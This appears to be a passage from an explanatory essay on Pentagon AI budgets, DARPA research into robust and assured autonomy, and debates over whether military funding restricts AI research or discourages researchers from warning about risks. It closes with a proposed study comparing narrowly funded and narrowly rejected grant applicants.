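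The Pentagon's budget for AI has meanwhile grown far beyond research grants. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them their own budget category (Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*). The request for 2027 is much larger, as the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows:

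| Item requested for 2027 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Drones, the logistics to support them, and defences against enemy drones | $53.6 billion |
| Computing infrastructure for AI | $46.0 billion |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | $2.4 billion |
| Extra money for priority AI projects | $0.5 billion |

The Pentagon may not get all this money. It asked for it through reconciliation, a special legislative procedure separate from the yearly defence budget (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

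Very little of this money would pay for the sort of research that DARPA funded in the 1960s. The drone money includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed vehicles and $14.4 billion to defend against hostile ones, compared with $4.5 billion for the software and testing that let such machines work together. The $46 billion is for data centres and smaller computers near the front. By comparison, the Pentagon requested $25.7 billion for all its science and technology, from batteries to hypersonic defence, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

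The label "research" in the Pentagon's budget is a poor guide to what the money is for. The "research, development, test and evaluation" category includes $16.3 billion for strengthening the Pentagon's suppliers, mostly makers of missiles and their parts.

Steering private AI companies with grants would be much harder than steering universities. In the 1980s, government money was very important to AI research, and most of it came from the Pentagon. Private companies now develop the leading models and can earn far more from other customers than from the Pentagon. Anthropic, for example, risked its agreement with the Pentagon rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon therefore influences such companies more through contract terms and the threat of exclusion than by choosing their research topics.

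A robotics professor is in a weaker position than a company that can sell chatbot subscriptions, and the Pentagon is more interested than most other customers in a drone that flies without a radio link. If the Pentagon decides that finding tanks among trees is the important problem, more doctoral students will work on it.

The $46 billion could also make the Pentagon less dependent on suppliers that set conditions. The plan includes government-owned computers and a "strategic training core", on which the Pentagon could presumably train its own models. Outsiders would then hear less about the models' faults, because no company would have its own reasons to publish them.

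### Paying people to find the flaws

Some military money pays for research into safer AI. In August 2021 DARPA asked for ways to help vehicles, ships and drone swarms cope with events their designers hadn't foreseen. In May 2022 it sought "assured" systems that combine neural networks with logical reasoning, because machine learning alone had not made highly autonomous systems trustworthy enough. A 2020 call for university research covered adversarial machine learning, the study of how an enemy can fool an AI with misleading inputs and how to prevent it.

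The Pentagon wants autonomous systems that people trust enough to use. The 2022 call describes trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy", and the Pentagon later gave the same reason for its Responsible AI plan. A drone that copes well with smoke and decoys is less likely to hit a school bus, so a commander will use it more often. Whether this saves lives overall depends on how much more often. Robustness also wouldn't have helped at Minab if the target list was out of date, because a robust system can still hit the wrong building. The research has civilian uses too, since a driverless car also has to cope with things its designers didn't expect.

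This work fits badly with the idea that the Pentagon hides the weaknesses of AI. To pay people to fix a flaw, officials have to describe it. In 2018, when Maven was already using AI to label drone footage, anyone could read that the Pentagon considered deep learning fragile. An official who wants a bigger research budget even has a reason to exaggerate the flaw.

Few voters read funding calls, and the calls cover methods in general, not how often a particular weapon selects the wrong target.

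### Will military competition close off research?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, worry that civilian science could suffer if AI becomes essential to warfare. The same methods can guide a warehouse robot and an armed one, so governments will be tempted to keep civilian advances from rivals. They might censor papers, stop scientists from travelling or refuse visas to foreign students. The United States had already refused entry to some Chinese researchers and restricted exports of advanced chips.

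They argue that such restrictions would be ineffective as well as harmful. The software is already widespread, and a drone doesn't need the best chips. Shield AI's V-BAT, which can fly in autonomous swarms, needs a computer that performs about 100 trillion operations a second, while the American export limit in 2023 was 4,800 trillion. (This argument holds for drones but not for large models that run in data centres.) They also cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who became the father of China's rocket programme.

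The evidence for these forecasts is mixed so far. When the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it restricted products, not scientific papers. Carnegie Mellon's publication policy shows that a university can take a great deal of military money without accepting general secrecy. But a restriction on publishing would be hard to notice from outside, because outsiders wouldn't know that the withheld papers existed.

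Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities to treat military money like money from industry, which often comes with ethics training and administrative oversight to prevent biased research. They consider much of the military money harmless and don't ask universities to refuse it. A follow-up paper with partly different authors, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, proposes that institutions disclose their military funding and let students choose whether to join classified projects. It also suggests review boards like those for dangerous biological research.

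The 2024 paper also warns against too much public alarm, because a backlash against autonomous weapons could lead to limits on AI research in general. It recommends regulating the weapons and military data instead. So even researchers who want strict limits on these weapons have something to lose if the public becomes frightened of AI as a whole.

### Chinese universities

China's government has made "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology and expertise between civilian institutions and the armed forces, a foundation of its plans for military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an estimate that 48 universities and 45 enterprises in China were working on uncrewed undersea vehicles by 2021. Tianjin's city government promotes dozens of such vehicles as suitable for both civilian and military use. The United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing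 to AI weapons.

The blacklist shows that the Chinese military works with many universities, but not how much it pays them or whether it changes what they study. A count of institutions can't be compared with Carnegie Mellon's 42%, and it gives a university with one small sonar project the same weight as one that designs submarines. The list also reflects the judgement of a rival government. A fair comparison with the United States would need Chinese funding calls and university accounts.

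Military ties to AI research also extend beyond the two largest powers. In 2018, AI researchers from 30 countries signed a letter of protest when KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a department that combined academic and military research.

### Do funded researchers speak differently about risk?

Military money could keep researchers quiet without anyone giving an order. Finn and DuPont report that some members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility lost opportunities because military funding was so dominant, and that a major computing conference refused the group a booth. Members of another Silicon Valley group who worked on defence contracts risked losing their security clearances. The founders at Xerox were safer because their managers, though they didn't support the activism, didn't threaten them over it.

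Funding may also affect what people believe. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from an advisory panel for President Reagan's missile shield because he thought the shield's software could never be trustworthy. He wrote that he "could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone" and that several speakers at the first meeting could hardly hide their delight at the "unbounded set of technical challenges", though he considered the goal unattainable. An impossible project can fund a researcher for life, so the researcher may sincerely believe that it is only difficult.

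Some people with military ties, including Parnas, have nonetheless been openly critical. JASON told its sponsor that deep learning was weak on reliability. Sireesh Gururaja, who co-wrote the study of funding calls, acknowledges in it that military money partly supports his other work. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College co-wrote the follow-up paper on regulating AI weapons. These cases show that military money doesn't silence everyone, though it may still silence some people.

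Comparing researchers who have military grants with those who don't would be misleading, because people who strongly object to military AI tend not to apply. If the grant holders turned out to be less worried, they might have been less worried before they applied.

A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won a Pentagon grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have held similar views before the decision, so any later difference would probably be due to the money. Readers who didn't know who had won could note every warning about military AI in each applicant's papers, interviews and open letters from the three years before and after the decision. The applicants would also answer a confidential survey. If the winners warned less in public than the losers but were just as worried in private, the money would have affected their willingness to speak. If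 they were also less worried in private, it would have affected their beliefs.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 20% of rejected applicants publicly warn about military AI and only 15% of grant winners do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 900 people in each group, so it would have to combine many grant programmes over several years. It would also need the names and scores of those rejected, which only the Pentagon could supply.
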